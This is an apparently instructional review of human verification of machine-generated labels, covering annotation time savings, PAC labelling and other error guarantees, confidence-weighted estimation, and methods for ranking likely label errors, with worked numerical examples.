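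Trials with longer videos in *GAZE* (2025) point to a similar saving of 28% to 32%. An hour of video took 43 minutes of human work, against a baseline of 60 minutes, the length of the video itself. A checker who must still watch most of the footage cannot save much more. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a system that generates video of virtual cities, reports a larger saving. Five annotators needed two days to mark the faults in 150 generated videos from scratch and one day to correct a model's marks.

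Checking labels on text saves a similarly limited amount of time, because annotators still have to read each passage. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) gave two annotators 40 passages of Polish text with a language model's yes-or-no labels for 24 emotions and other qualities. The annotators checked the labels and changed those they disagreed with. When the researchers later removed the model's labels, the work took about 50% longer, so checking had saved about a third of the time. Two people and 40 passages are too few for a precise figure, and at least one larger experiment found that suggestions saved no time.

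Savings look much larger for documents with many small labels on one page. In Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues' *GAIDA* (2026), an annotator assigned a type, such as "question" or "answer", to each piece of text on a scanned form. This took 1 minute 53 seconds per form from scratch and 36 seconds with suggestions that were about 79% correct. For shop receipts, suggestions that were about 87% correct cut the time from 1 minute 39 seconds to 26 seconds. The measured savings were 68% for forms and 74% for receipts, compared with the 53% and 58% predicted by the one-step formula with ca = 3 and cv = 1, assuming that fixing a label takes as long as labelling from scratch.

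The design probably explains some of the gap. One annotator did all the work, always labelled from scratch first, and saw the same documents again a week later. The correct answers were visible, and the clock ran until the annotator's labels matched them. The annotator therefore did not have to decide whether a label was right, which is much of the work of a real check. The study measures the effort of editing labels and, like the 2023 experiment, does not measure missed errors.

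In medicine, people often correct the outline of an organ instead of a class label. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews a project in which one physician outlined 933 hearts in CT scans while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each with the model's help, compared with 421 seconds by hand. These timings exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more. In 20 comparisons, the corrected outlines overlapped closely with hand-drawn ones, so working faster did not obviously reduce accuracy.

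In another study that Sporring reviews, two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's output and labelling images fully. Models trained on the two sets of labels produced measurements that matched held-out data about equally well, with an R² of 0.80 for corrections and 0.75 for full labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sporring also warns against measuring effort by the number of clicks or drawn objects. In one project, working with a model that improved along the way cut the number of hand-drawn cells from 663 to 167, but that count leaves out the time the person spent inspecting the other cells.

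Checking time also changes during a project. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one expert who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin inventories and retrained the program after each batch. The first 204 sentences took 8.8 hours and the last 200 took 1.6 hours. The first batch contained far more long sentences than the others, so the second, which took 5.3 hours, is a fairer starting point. Between the fourth batch and the ninth, the time halved from 3.2 hours to 1.6, although the share of the program's output that needed correction had levelled off, so some of the gain may have come from the expert's practice. A project that times its checkers only at the start will overestimate the total time.

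### What a yes or no answer tells

A check is quick partly because the answer gives little information. A yes settles the label, but a no rules out only one class, leaving 99 possible if there are 100.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a question whose two outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is p, and the checker never errs, the average answer carries

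H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.19 bits at p = 0.97. At 0.97 nearly every answer is the yes that everyone expected, and it leaves the dataset as it was. A full label from 100 equally likely classes carries log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Mistakes by the checker lower the information further. If 92.3% of answers are right, and mistakes are equally common on right and wrong labels, an answer at p = 0.5 carries about 0.6 bits.

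Checking uncertain labels yields more information but takes more time, because more of them need repair. As p, the probability that the machine label is correct, falls from 0.97 to 0.5, the information per check rises fivefold, but the share of labels that need repair rises from 3% to 50%. If a check takes 0.4 times as long as labelling from scratch (tV = 0.4 tA), the average time for checking and repair rises from 43% to 90% of the time for full labelling. As p falls below 0.5, each check yields less information because the answers become more predictable again, while repairs keep getting more frequent.

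When an annotator rejects a label, asking about a second one is sometimes faster than labelling from scratch. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "fox" 0.3. If the annotator rejects "cat", the probability of "fox" rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This is above the break-even point of 0.4, so asking about "fox" is faster on average than labelling from scratch.

Another way to avoid repairing rejected labels is to train on the "no" answers. Hu and colleagues tested this with a simulated annotator on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. One model learned from 10,000 full labels. Another learned from 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no answers, about the same number of bits in total if each answer counts as one. Both also learned from photographs without a full label. The first model reached 69.8% accuracy. The "yes" answers gave the second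 model over 25,000 extra correct labels, but most were for photographs it could already classify, and it reached 69.4% when trained without the "no" answers. When training also pushed the probability of each excluded class to zero, accuracy rose to 73.8%. On ImageNet the gain over full labels alone was smaller, from 58.2% to 60.4%.

Checks and full labels that provide the same number of bits can take different amounts of time. On CIFAR-100, 47,000 checks replaced 7,000 full labels, which saves time only if a full label takes more than 6.7 times as long as a check. On ImageNet the ratio must exceed about 10, and the group's own estimate is 22. Nobody timed people on CIFAR-100, and at a ratio of three or four the checks would have taken longer than the labels they replaced.

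The experiments also tested whether asking about the labels most likely to be wrong improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, asking about the model's least confident labels produced fewer yes answers than asking at random (18,000 compared with 25,300), but raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. On the harder Mini-ImageNet, where the model was much weaker, the same choice lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 42.6%, because too many of the answers were no, and each no ruled out only one of the hundred classes.

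## Theory: guarantees on the errors that remain

In the running example, the project chose to check 2,000 of its 10,000 labels and accepted whatever errors remained. To get a statistical guarantee, the project instead first decides what share of errors it can tolerate, then uses expert labels on a random sample to determine how many machine labels it can keep.

### PAC labelling

Candès and colleagues call their method PAC labelling. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of machine learning. A project picks two numbers, a tolerated error ε and a risk of failure α, and the method guarantees that

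P(share of wrong labels in the finished dataset ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

If both numbers are 5%, at least 95 of 100 such projects will end up with no more than 5% of their labels wrong. Chance enters only through the random sample. The guarantee holds regardless of how the items arose or how accurate the model is.

Every machine label needs an uncertainty score, such as one minus the model's confidence. The method keeps the machine labels whose uncertainty is below a threshold, and experts label all the other items. A higher threshold saves more expert labels but lets in more errors. To measure this, let L(u) be the number of wrong machine labels with an uncertainty of u or less, divided by the number of items in the whole dataset. Nobody knows L(u) in advance, so the method estimates it:

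1. Experts label m items drawn at random from the whole dataset.
2. For each uncertainty level u, the method counts the sampled items that have an uncertainty of u or less and a wrong machine label. From this count it calculates an upper bound on L(u) that holds with probability 1 − α.
3. Starting with the most confident label, it moves up through the levels and stops at the first one where the upper bound exceeds ε.
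4. The machine labels below that level stay, and experts label every item at or above it.

Step 3 may test thousands of levels. Each bound can be wrong with a probability of 5%, so some are likely to be wrong, and statisticians usually compensate by making every test stricter. PAC labelling doesn't need this correction because L(u) never falls as u increases. There is therefore one tipping point, the lowest level at which L(u) is above ε, and any threshold at or below it is safe. The method can go past the tipping point and choose an unsafe threshold only if the upper bound there is at most ε while the true value is above ε. The probability of a mistake in that one bound is at most α, and mistakes at other levels cannot cause a failure on their own.

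### A worked example

Suppose experts label a random 500 of the 10,000 items, and ε and α are both 5%. A simple upper bound uses the normal approximation. If p̂ is the number of errors at or below a level divided by 500, then

upper bound = p̂ + 1.645 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/500]

| Uncertainty up to | Errors in the sample | p̂ | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.5% | passes |
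| 0.15 | 18 | 3.6% | 4.97% | passes |
| 0.16 | 19 | 3.8% | 5.2% | fails |
| 0.17 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.4% | fails |

The method stops at an uncertainty of 0.16. Suppose 350 of the 500 sampled items, or 70%, fall below this. Then about 7,000 of the 10,000 machine labels pass. Experts label the other 3,000 items and have already labelled about 350 of the 7,000 for the sample, so the project needs 3,350 expert labels and saves about two-thirds of the expert labelling. The finished dataset should have an error of about 3.4%. The gap between this and the tolerated 5% results from having only 500 sampled items.

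The normal approximation is unreliable when errors are rare. With no errors in the sample, it gives an upper bound of zero, whereas an exact calculation gives 0.6%. Candès and colleagues tried both this approximation and a stricter bound that is valid for any sample size. With the approximation, the 95th percentile of the error across runs was between 5.1% and 5.9%, slightly above the 5% target. The stricter bound met the target on all five datasets, but its label savings were usually a few percentage points lower.

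### How many expert labels it saves

The main tests used the stricter bound, with ε and α set to 5%, and drew a new random sample 1,000 times for each dataset. The last column gives the error that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

| Dataset | Model | Error of machine labels alone | Expert labels saved | Error after PAC labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
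| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| Headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet v2 | ResNet-152 | 35.3% | 39% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

The number of expert labels saved depends on how well the uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones, as well as on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o made half as many errors on the misinformation texts as ResNet-152, an image classifier, made on ImageNet v2, but it saved fewer than half as many expert labels. The guarantee still holds when the scores are poor, but experts then have to label most of the dataset.

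The alternative is to set a fixed threshold and have experts label every item whose uncertainty is at least that high. A threshold of 10% left errors in 10.1% of the global-warming dataset and 7.1% of the misinformation dataset. A threshold of 5% was safe on the misinformation texts but saved only 2.7% of the expert labels. On ImageNet, however, the 10% threshold saved as many labels as PAC labelling and left fewer errors, probably because it needs no expert sample. A fixed threshold can therefore work very well, but checking whether it has requires a sample of expert labels.

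Using a second model can increase the savings. On the news articles, PAC labelling saved about 14% of the expert labels with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a router, a small model that picks one of the two for each article, raised the saving to 42%. The router is trained to minimise the number of articles that end up above the threshold, not just to pick the more accurate model, because a model that is always right but always unsure would save no labels. Candès and colleagues also trained a new uncertainty score alongside the router, so the gain does not come from routing alone.

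The method also works for numerical labels if ε limits the average size of the errors. For protein structures predicted by the model AlphaFold, the group set ε at 0.36, roughly the difference between two laboratory measurements of the same protein. This saved about 20% of the measurements, and a looser limit of 1.0 saved 34%.

All these models are old. A current model could save much more, but may not if it is overconfident. The best later test also used small models. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran PAC labelling with two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, logic and programming. When uncertainty was measured from the models' internal probabilities, the average error over 100 runs was between 2.4% and 4.0%, below the 5% target.

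An average error below 5% does not show that 95% of runs stayed below 5%. On one benchmark the average was 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so if the runs followed a bell curve, about a fifth exceeded the target. Some of these excesses may come from chance variation in the test items, since this version of the guarantee covers the average over all possible items and not each finite test set.

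Zeng and colleagues also extend the method to three sources of labels, with one threshold between the quick model and the reasoning model and another between the reasoning model and a person. On a set of 500 maths problems, this cut the cost by 79%, while PAC labelling with only one of the models cut it by 71% or 67%, depending on the model. In these figures, a human label is priced at 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer, and the human labels used to set the thresholds are left out. The figures are not comparable with the savings in the table above. When the reasoning model stated its confidence in words, PAC labelling cost 6% and 22% more than human labels alone on two of the benchmarks, because the project paid for the model's long answers and still needed people to label nearly every item.

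### Errors among the machine-labelled items

PAC labelling limits the error over the whole dataset, including the items that experts labelled, so the error rate among the machine labels it keeps can be much higher than ε. The difference was large with the fixed 10% threshold on the news articles. It left machine labels on 17.8% of the articles and errors on 3.0% of all the articles, so about one machine label in six was wrong. PAC labelling allowed more errors on the same articles, so its machine labels were probably no better.

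This is harmless if the project publishes the mixed dataset and every item counts equally. It matters if someone later trains a model on the machine-labelled part or drops the hard items, which the experts labelled. Two other methods limit the error among the machine-labelled items alone.

Threshold-based auto-labelling is the older of the two, and commercial services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth use something like it. It works in rounds. A model trains on a few human labels, and a separate random set of human labels, the validation set, determines the lowest confidence threshold at which the model's error is acceptable. The model then labels everything above that threshold, and these items leave the pool. People label some of the remaining items, and a new model trains on the larger set of human labels. Unlike in self-training, the machine labels never enter the training data.

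Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* that even a poor model can label a lot of data this way. In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, so any single linear classifier was wrong on half the points. Over several rounds, linear classifiers still labelled nearly all the points with an error below 1%, because each labelled only the region where it was reliable.

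The drawback is that people have to label a validation set in addition to the training data. The number of validation labels needed in each round grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many. The group also proved that the method needs at least this many, apart from logarithmic factors. If the validation set is too small, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error exceeds the estimate by more than the allowed margin.

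The number of human labels needed depends heavily on the task. On film reviews with two classes and a target error of 5%, 500 training labels and 200 validation labels were enough for the machine to label 68% of the pool, with an error of 2.3%. Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, was much harder. With a target error of 10%, people supplied 10,000 training labels.

| Validation labels | Share labelled by machine | Error among machine labels |
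|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 6,000 | 10% | 10.6% |
| 8,000 | 26% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 9.0% |

The experiment set a separate threshold for each class, so 2,000 labels provided only about ten per class, too few to show that any threshold was safe. With 10,000 validation labels, people labelled 20,000 photographs so that the machine could label at most about 32,000. Leaving out the safety margin raised the machine's share to 44%, but its error was 13.4%, well above the target.

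The method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) needs only one model and one random sample. It compares the uncertainty of each new label with that of machine labels that experts have found to be wrong. Suppose experts label 500 items and find 50 errors. If a new label has a lower uncertainty than 45 of these 50, it gets a score of about 0.1, because few wrong labels have an uncertainty that low. This score is a p-value, so a wrong label has at most a 10% chance of scoring 0.1 or less.

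The method then accepts as many labels as it can while

cut-off × estimated number of wrong labels ≤ target × number of accepted labels

In this example, 9,500 items remain, and the method estimates that about 967 have wrong labels. If 7,000 labels have a p-value of 0.36 or less and are accepted, about 0.36 × 967 = 348 of them should be wrong. This is 4.97% of 7,000, so a cut-off of 0.36 meets a 5% target.

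With 1,000 expert labels and a target error rate of 10%, the image classifier DenseNet-161 could label 73% of the remaining ImageNet photographs, and on average 9.98% of the accepted labels were wrong. A weaker model, CLIP, could label 30%. The guarantee applies to the average error over many runs, but a project runs the method only once. In one set of tests with a 10% target, 48% of runs exceeded the target, though nine in ten stayed below 11.4%. With only ten expert labels, the worst tenth of runs had error rates above 21%.

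Huang and colleagues also applied PAC labelling to ImageNet with CLIP. With a 5% error target for the whole dataset, 12.9% of the machine labels that PAC labelling accepted were wrong. Their own method reduced this error rate to 5.0% but accepted only 26% of the correct machine labels, compared with 54% for PAC labelling.

| Method | Where it counts errors | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | All items, including those labelled by experts | At most ε in at least 1 − α of runs |
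| Threshold-based auto-labelling | Machine-labelled items only | With high probability, at most the target plus a margin that shrinks with more validation labels |
| Selective auto-labelling | Accepted machine labels only | At most the target on average over runs |

A "5% error guarantee" can therefore describe very different datasets. The last two rows are more relevant than the first for self-training, which may use the accepted machine labels without the expert ones.

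### Guarantees for estimates

When the goal is only an estimate, Zrnic and Candès's method checks each item with a known probability π and divides each error found by π. If a machine label is off by e, the average correction is π × e/π = e, which equals the error. This holds however bad the model is, provided that π is above zero for every item and the checks give the right answer.

The running example shows what goes wrong without these weights. Suppose the model labels 3,000 of 10,000 comments as hostile and a perfect checker is available. The model's 1,000 errors are distributed as follows.

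| Group | Comments | Hostile comments missed | Harmless comments labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Others | 8,000 | 40 | 360 |

The true number of hostile comments is 3,000 + 440 − 560 = 2,880, or 28.8%. The uncorrected machine labels give 30%. Checking the 2,000 least confident labels fixes 600 errors and improves the dataset, but the corrections add 400 comments to the hostile count and remove only 200, so the estimate rises to 32%, further from the truth than before. Treating the 2,000 comments as typical, and multiplying their net correction of 200 by five, would give 40%.

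Now suppose the project checks each of the least confident comments with a probability of 0.4 and each of the others with a probability of 0.15. This also takes 2,000 checks on average, 800 in the first group and 1,200 in the second. In the first group, the checker finds about 160 hostile comments that the machine missed and 80 that it wrongly labeled hostile. The net correction is 80, and dividing it by 0.4 gives 200. In the second group, the checker finds about 6 missed comments and 54 wrongly labeled hostile. The net correction is −48, and dividing it by 0.15 gives −320. The estimate is 3,000 + 200 − 320 = 2,880, which is the true number.

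The estimate from a single run will not match the true number exactly. Each error in a comment checked with probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total, which gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points here. Checking every comment with probability 0.2 gives 0.63 points. Checking the uncertain comments with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.05 gives 0.88 points, because each error found among the confident labels then counts 20 times. The best plan for an estimate therefore uses more than half of its checks on labels that are probably correct, which would hardly be checked if the goal were a clean dataset.

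*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a method for language models called confidence-driven inference. The model labels a text, then gives its confidence that the label is right. As human labels come in, a second model learns to predict the size of the error from this confidence. Ideally, the probability that a human checks a label is proportional to the square root of the label's expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, this is the square root of the error rate, so a group with six times as many errors per comment, like the least confident one above, should get about 2.4 times as many checks per comment.

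The method also adjusts how much the machine labels count, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = average over all items of [λ × machine label + (human label − λ × machine label)/π]

As before, the second term is zero for items that nobody checked. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula of Zrnic and Candès, and setting λ = 0 removes the machine labels from the estimate. The estimate is right on average for any λ, so we can choose the value that makes it most precise.

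In tests with GPT-4o, the method used 500 human labels to estimate five quantities. The table gives the change in effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model. With a gain of 30%, 500 labels give the same precision as 650 would without a model. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% confidence interval built from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the correct value.

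| Quantity | Confidence-driven checks | Random checks | Coverage with model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement in global-warming headlines | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

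The last column gives the best reason for human checks. For the headlines, GPT-4o's labels alone suggested that affirming words such as "proven" go with agreement that global warming is a serious concern, but the human labels showed the opposite. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more on this dataset than on the other two. An estimate can still be wrong when agreement on individual labels is high, if the errors all push it in the same direction.

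The comparison between the two kinds of checks is less clear, because the experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing items by confidence from the benefit of adjusting λ. The version with random checks fixed λ at 1, which gave poor machine labels full weight. This may explain why it sometimes did worse than human labels alone. In the worked example above, where λ is 1 throughout, choosing by confidence helps about as much as making 20% more checks.

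A project can also improve precision by keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its final labels. Suppose a model gives a comment a well-calibrated 60% chance of being hostile. Recording the comment as 1 (hostile) means a correction of −1 in 40% of cases and none in the rest, so the average squared correction is 0.4. Recording it as 0.6 means a correction of +0.4 or −0.6, and the average square falls to 0.24, which makes the estimate less noisy.

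*Beyond Hard Labels* tested this idea with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. The task was to estimate how the labels vary with factors such as source or year. With direct correction, as in the formula with λ = 1, keeping the probabilities reduced the error of the estimates by 3.4% to 20.8%. When another model first learned from the human labels how to use the machine's output, the reduction was 0.6% to 4.1%. The probabilities helped in all nine combinations of model and dataset under both methods, but in only five without human labels.

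Direct correction can still be worse than using no model. On the comments used to study hate speech, correcting the final labels of each of the three models gave a larger error than using the same human labels alone. The learned correction with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine cases. As with λ, the human labels should determine how much weight the machine labels get.

### When the assumptions fail

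All of these guarantees assume that the expert's labels are correct. In the PAC example, experts supplied 3,350 of the 10,000 labels. If 4% of those are wrong, the finished dataset has another 134 errors that the guarantee does not cover, which add 1.3 percentage points to its error rate. On the news articles, where experts labelled 86% of the items, the same rate of expert error would add 3.4 points.

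Errors in the random sample do more damage, because the sample sets the threshold for all the other labels. Suppose the experts see the machine labels and, like the checker in the running example, accept a fifth of the wrong ones. If they report 18 errors, there were probably 22 or 23, and the upper bound should be about 6%, not 4.97%. The method would then keep machine labels that it should have sent to experts. If the experts instead mark correct labels as wrong, the method wastes expert labels on items it could have left to the machine. A project can avoid much of this by having experts label the sample from scratch, even if it uses quick checks elsewhere.

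For estimates, a second round of human review can help. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a design that allows ordinary annotators to make any kind of error and sends a random share of their labels to a more careful final review. The chance of review can be high when two annotators disagree and low when they agree, but it must never be zero, for the same reason that confident machine labels need some chance of a check. The design assumes that the final review is right, so it still needs some perfect labels, though fewer.

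The guarantees also assume that the sample represents the items the model will label. A project can easily ensure this for a finished collection by drawing the sample from it, but this is harder when data keeps arriving. Huang and colleagues set a threshold on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to artificially brightened ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the error among accepted labels rose only from 9.9% to about 11.7%, against a target of 10%, apparently because the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. A change that lowered accuracy without lowering confidence would raise the error among accepted labels more.

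After retraining, a threshold from the previous round no longer guarantees anything, because a model that has trained on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them. Each round therefore needs a new random sample. When Huang and colleagues used their method in a loop that labels handwritten digits over several rounds, the error was 5.6% against a target of 5%. Even if each round meets its target on average, the combined set of labels may not.

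For data that arrives in batches, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) replaces the single sample with a random sample from every batch. Their example is a pathologist who labels cells on a microscope slide region by region. On one pancreas slide with over 100,000 cells, the mix of cell types sometimes changed abruptly from one region to the next. For each cell, the method lists the plausible types and accepts the machine label without review if the list has at most one. Experts also label a random tenth of every batch. If the lists omit the true type too often in this sample, the method makes later lists longer, so fewer cells skip review.

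This keeps wrong automatic labels at or below the target share of all cells in the long run, however the data changes. In tests with a 10% target, up to 70% of the cells skipped expert review and the cumulative error stayed below 10%. The guarantee does not cover any single batch, so a sudden change can still cause many errors in one batch before the lists adjust. As in PAC labelling, the total includes cells that experts label, so the error rate among the automatic labels alone can be higher.

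The overall error can also be low when the model is wrong on nearly every item in a particular group. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 items belong to a rare class, and the model confidently mislabels all of them but makes no other errors below the threshold. The sample of 500 would contain about 15 of these errors, giving an upper bound of 4.3%. PAC labelling would accept the labels, and the dataset would meet its guarantee even though almost every item in the rare class was mislabelled. Huang and colleagues observed a milder case on a benchmark of exam questions, where the error among accepted labels met the target overall but exceeded it for questions about machine learning.

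They solved this by running the method separately for each subject, and Zhang and colleagues offer a version of their own method with a separate guarantee for each cell type. Each group then needs its own sample. With an exact bound and ε and α both at 5%, a group needs at least 59 sampled items before the method can keep any of its machine labels, and with only 59, none may be an error below the threshold. For a dataset with 200 classes, that is at least 11,800 expert labels.

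## Tests on datasets with known answers: finding the wrong labels

Even with a statistical guarantee, a project saves little human work unless its selection rule separates wrong labels from right ones well. Researchers measure this on datasets with gold labels. The rule ranks all the labels from most to least suspicious without using the gold labels, and the researchers count the wrong labels among the first k, where k is the number of checks a project has capacity for. In most of these tests nobody checks the labels by hand, so the results measure error recall but not the mistakes a human checker would make.

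### Scoring a ranking

Suppose that three of ten labels are wrong, and a rule ranks them first, third and eighth.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Precision so far | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| Error recall so far | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

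Precision is the share of checked labels that are wrong. After five checks, precision is 2/5, or 40%, and error recall is 2/3, or 67%. Average precision combines the two in one number, the mean of the precision values at the positions in the checking order where wrong labels appear. Here it is (100% + 67% + 38%)/3 = 68%. It would be 100% if the three wrong labels were checked first.

A long list in random order has an average precision close to the share of wrong labels. An average precision of 92% is therefore excellent for a dataset where 5% of the labels are wrong, but barely better than random order where 91% are wrong, as in one of the datasets below.

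The results also depend on where the errors come from. Some researchers replace a few correct labels at random, so they know exactly which labels are wrong. But a random replacement is often an obvious mistake, such as "cat" on a photograph of a lorry, while real errors tend to be confusions between similar things. Other researchers have experts review every label, which is expensive, so these datasets are small. A cheaper method is to review only the labels that some earlier rule flagged. Any wrong label that the earlier rule missed then counts as correct, and a new rule scores lower for flagging it.

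People labeled most of the datasets in these tests, so any good model can provide an independent check on the labels. When a model assigned the labels, a second model may make the same mistakes, so these tests may overstate how well wrong machine-generated labels can be found.

### The labelling model's own confidence

The simplest rule ranks labels by the confidence of the model that assigned them, lowest first. If the model's probabilities are not available, the project can ask it to state its confidence in words. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) tested this with seven language models on 1,097 entries from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and laboratory tests of them. Labels with high stated confidence differed from the reference labels at most 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B also gave some labels medium confidence,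 and those differed 33% and 100% of the time, respectively. The reference labels were "silver", meaning less reliable than gold-standard labels, so some of these differences may be errors in the reference.

Checking only the uncertain labels can miss most of the errors (low recall) even when many of those labels are wrong (high precision). Suppose a model gives 9,500 of 10,000 labels high confidence and the other 500 medium confidence, and that 5% of the high-confidence labels and 33% of the medium-confidence labels are wrong. Checking all the medium-confidence labels finds 165 errors but misses the 475 among the high-confidence labels, which are 74% of the total. If the model uses only two or three levels of confidence, the project also can't rank the high-confidence labels to decide which to check first.

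### A verifier model trained on known mistakes

A selection rule can use evidence beyond the model's confidence. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model labels each text and explains its choice. A trained verifier model then scores each label, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores.

According to Megagon Labs, which took part in the study, the verifier model uses 150 features. Of these, 70 describe the text, such as its readability, and 7 describe the label, such as the language model's score for it. The other 73 describe the explanation, including how well someone could predict the label from it. The researchers looked at the 100, 200 and 300 lowest-scoring items on several datasets, and the verifier model identified wrong labels better than a rule based only on the language model's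 own score.

The drawback is that people have to check some labels before the verifier model can select any, because it learns from examples of right and wrong labels. It may also give a high score to a kind of mistake that wasn't in those examples.

### Disagreement between models

Yi's Double Triangle Annotation sends a person only the fields on which two models disagree. It needs neither probabilities nor training labels. The models come from different companies, and the person sees the document and both readings. A second pair of models and a second person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

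The main test used one page of an 1887 directory of French doctors, with about 380 fields such as names and addresses. To provide gold labels, two annotators had transcribed the page without a model. The four models alone had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. One person corrected 70 fields and the other 100, which lowered the rates to 3.0% and 0.8%. After the final review, the rate was 0.3%.

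Two errors remained. One was a name split across two lines as "Tai-bout". Claude and Qwen both read it as "Taitbout", so the first person never saw it. In the second pair, Llama also read "Taitbout" but Grok read "Taihout", and the second person, who saw the disagreement, wrongly chose "Taitbout". This matched the first result, so the final reviewer never saw the field. The other error was a missing accent, which was so faint in print that Llama and Grok both dropped it.

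Yi argues that such shared errors are rare because the chance that two independent models are both wrong is at most the product of their error rates. For Claude and Qwen, that product is 8.7% × 4.4%, or about 0.4%. The argument fails if the same items, such as a faint accent, are difficult for both models.

Shared mistakes can greatly reduce error recall. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two models each mislabel 1,000 of 10,000 items. If their mistakes are independent, they share about 100 of them. The models then disagree on about 1,800 items, and checking those items finds about 900 of the first model's errors. If they share 500 mistakes, they disagree on only 1,000 items, and checking those finds 500 of the first model's errors. The second pair agrees more often and needs fewer checks, but about five times as many errors remain in the accepted labels. A high rate of agreement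 is therefore weak evidence that the accepted labels are right.

Yi later applied the method to 210 columns of text from the directories. The two pairs of models agreed on 80% and 75% of the fields. Yi then dropped the columns with too much disagreement, and on the remaining 60 columns the rates were 88% and 86%. A project that has to keep every column should expect the lower rates.

Models often disagree with labels that are right, so only some of these checks find an error. In *Are LLMs Better Than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 items from each of four datasets on whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They averaged the probabilities from GPT-4 and PaLM 2 over four wordings of the question. Where the label implied by this average differed from the dataset's, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label. The models disagreed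 with about 182 of the 640 labels, and 84 of those were wrong, a precision of 46%. Precision ranged from 28% to 62% across the four datasets.

Precision was higher when the models were more certain. When their confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the flagged labels were wrong. A label from another source is therefore suspicious if a model confidently prefers a different one, whereas a model's own label is suspicious if its confidence is low.

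### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language model can also judge a label directly. Brunello and colleagues gave a model an English sentence with its translation into formal logic, and asked whether the translation was right. The model answered "yes", "no" or "?", and wrote a new formula unless the answer was "yes". They tested it on the 100 reviewed items from MALLS and 275 from FOLIO, a benchmark of short stories and conclusions with logical translations. About 42% of the original formulas in each set were wrong.

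A simulated reviewer checked the items from most to least suspicious, starting with any answers that the program could not read, then "?", then "no", then "yes". With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, the datasets reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer checked about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original formulas in random order would take 76% of either dataset.

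Ranking alone could not achieve this. The MALLS sample has 42 wrong formulas, so reaching 90% accuracy means fixing 32 of them, which would take at least 32 checks if the reviewer made every correction. Five checks fix at most five formulas, so Gemma's rewriting must have repaired a net total of at least 27. On FOLIO, 90 formulas needed fixing and the reviewer saw only about 55, so rewriting must have repaired at least about 35. The result is useful to anyone who wants a correct dataset, but much of the improvement came from a model correcting formulas without human review.

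The accuracy within each verdict is a better measure of the selection rule. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the proposed formulas were right 93% of the time after "yes", 51% after "no" and 28% after "?". One dataset was a control with no wrong formulas, so every "yes" there was bound to be right. Without it, the figure for "yes" falls to about 90%. Gemma answered "yes" to about half of the items in FOLIO and MALLS, and over 97% of those formulas were right.

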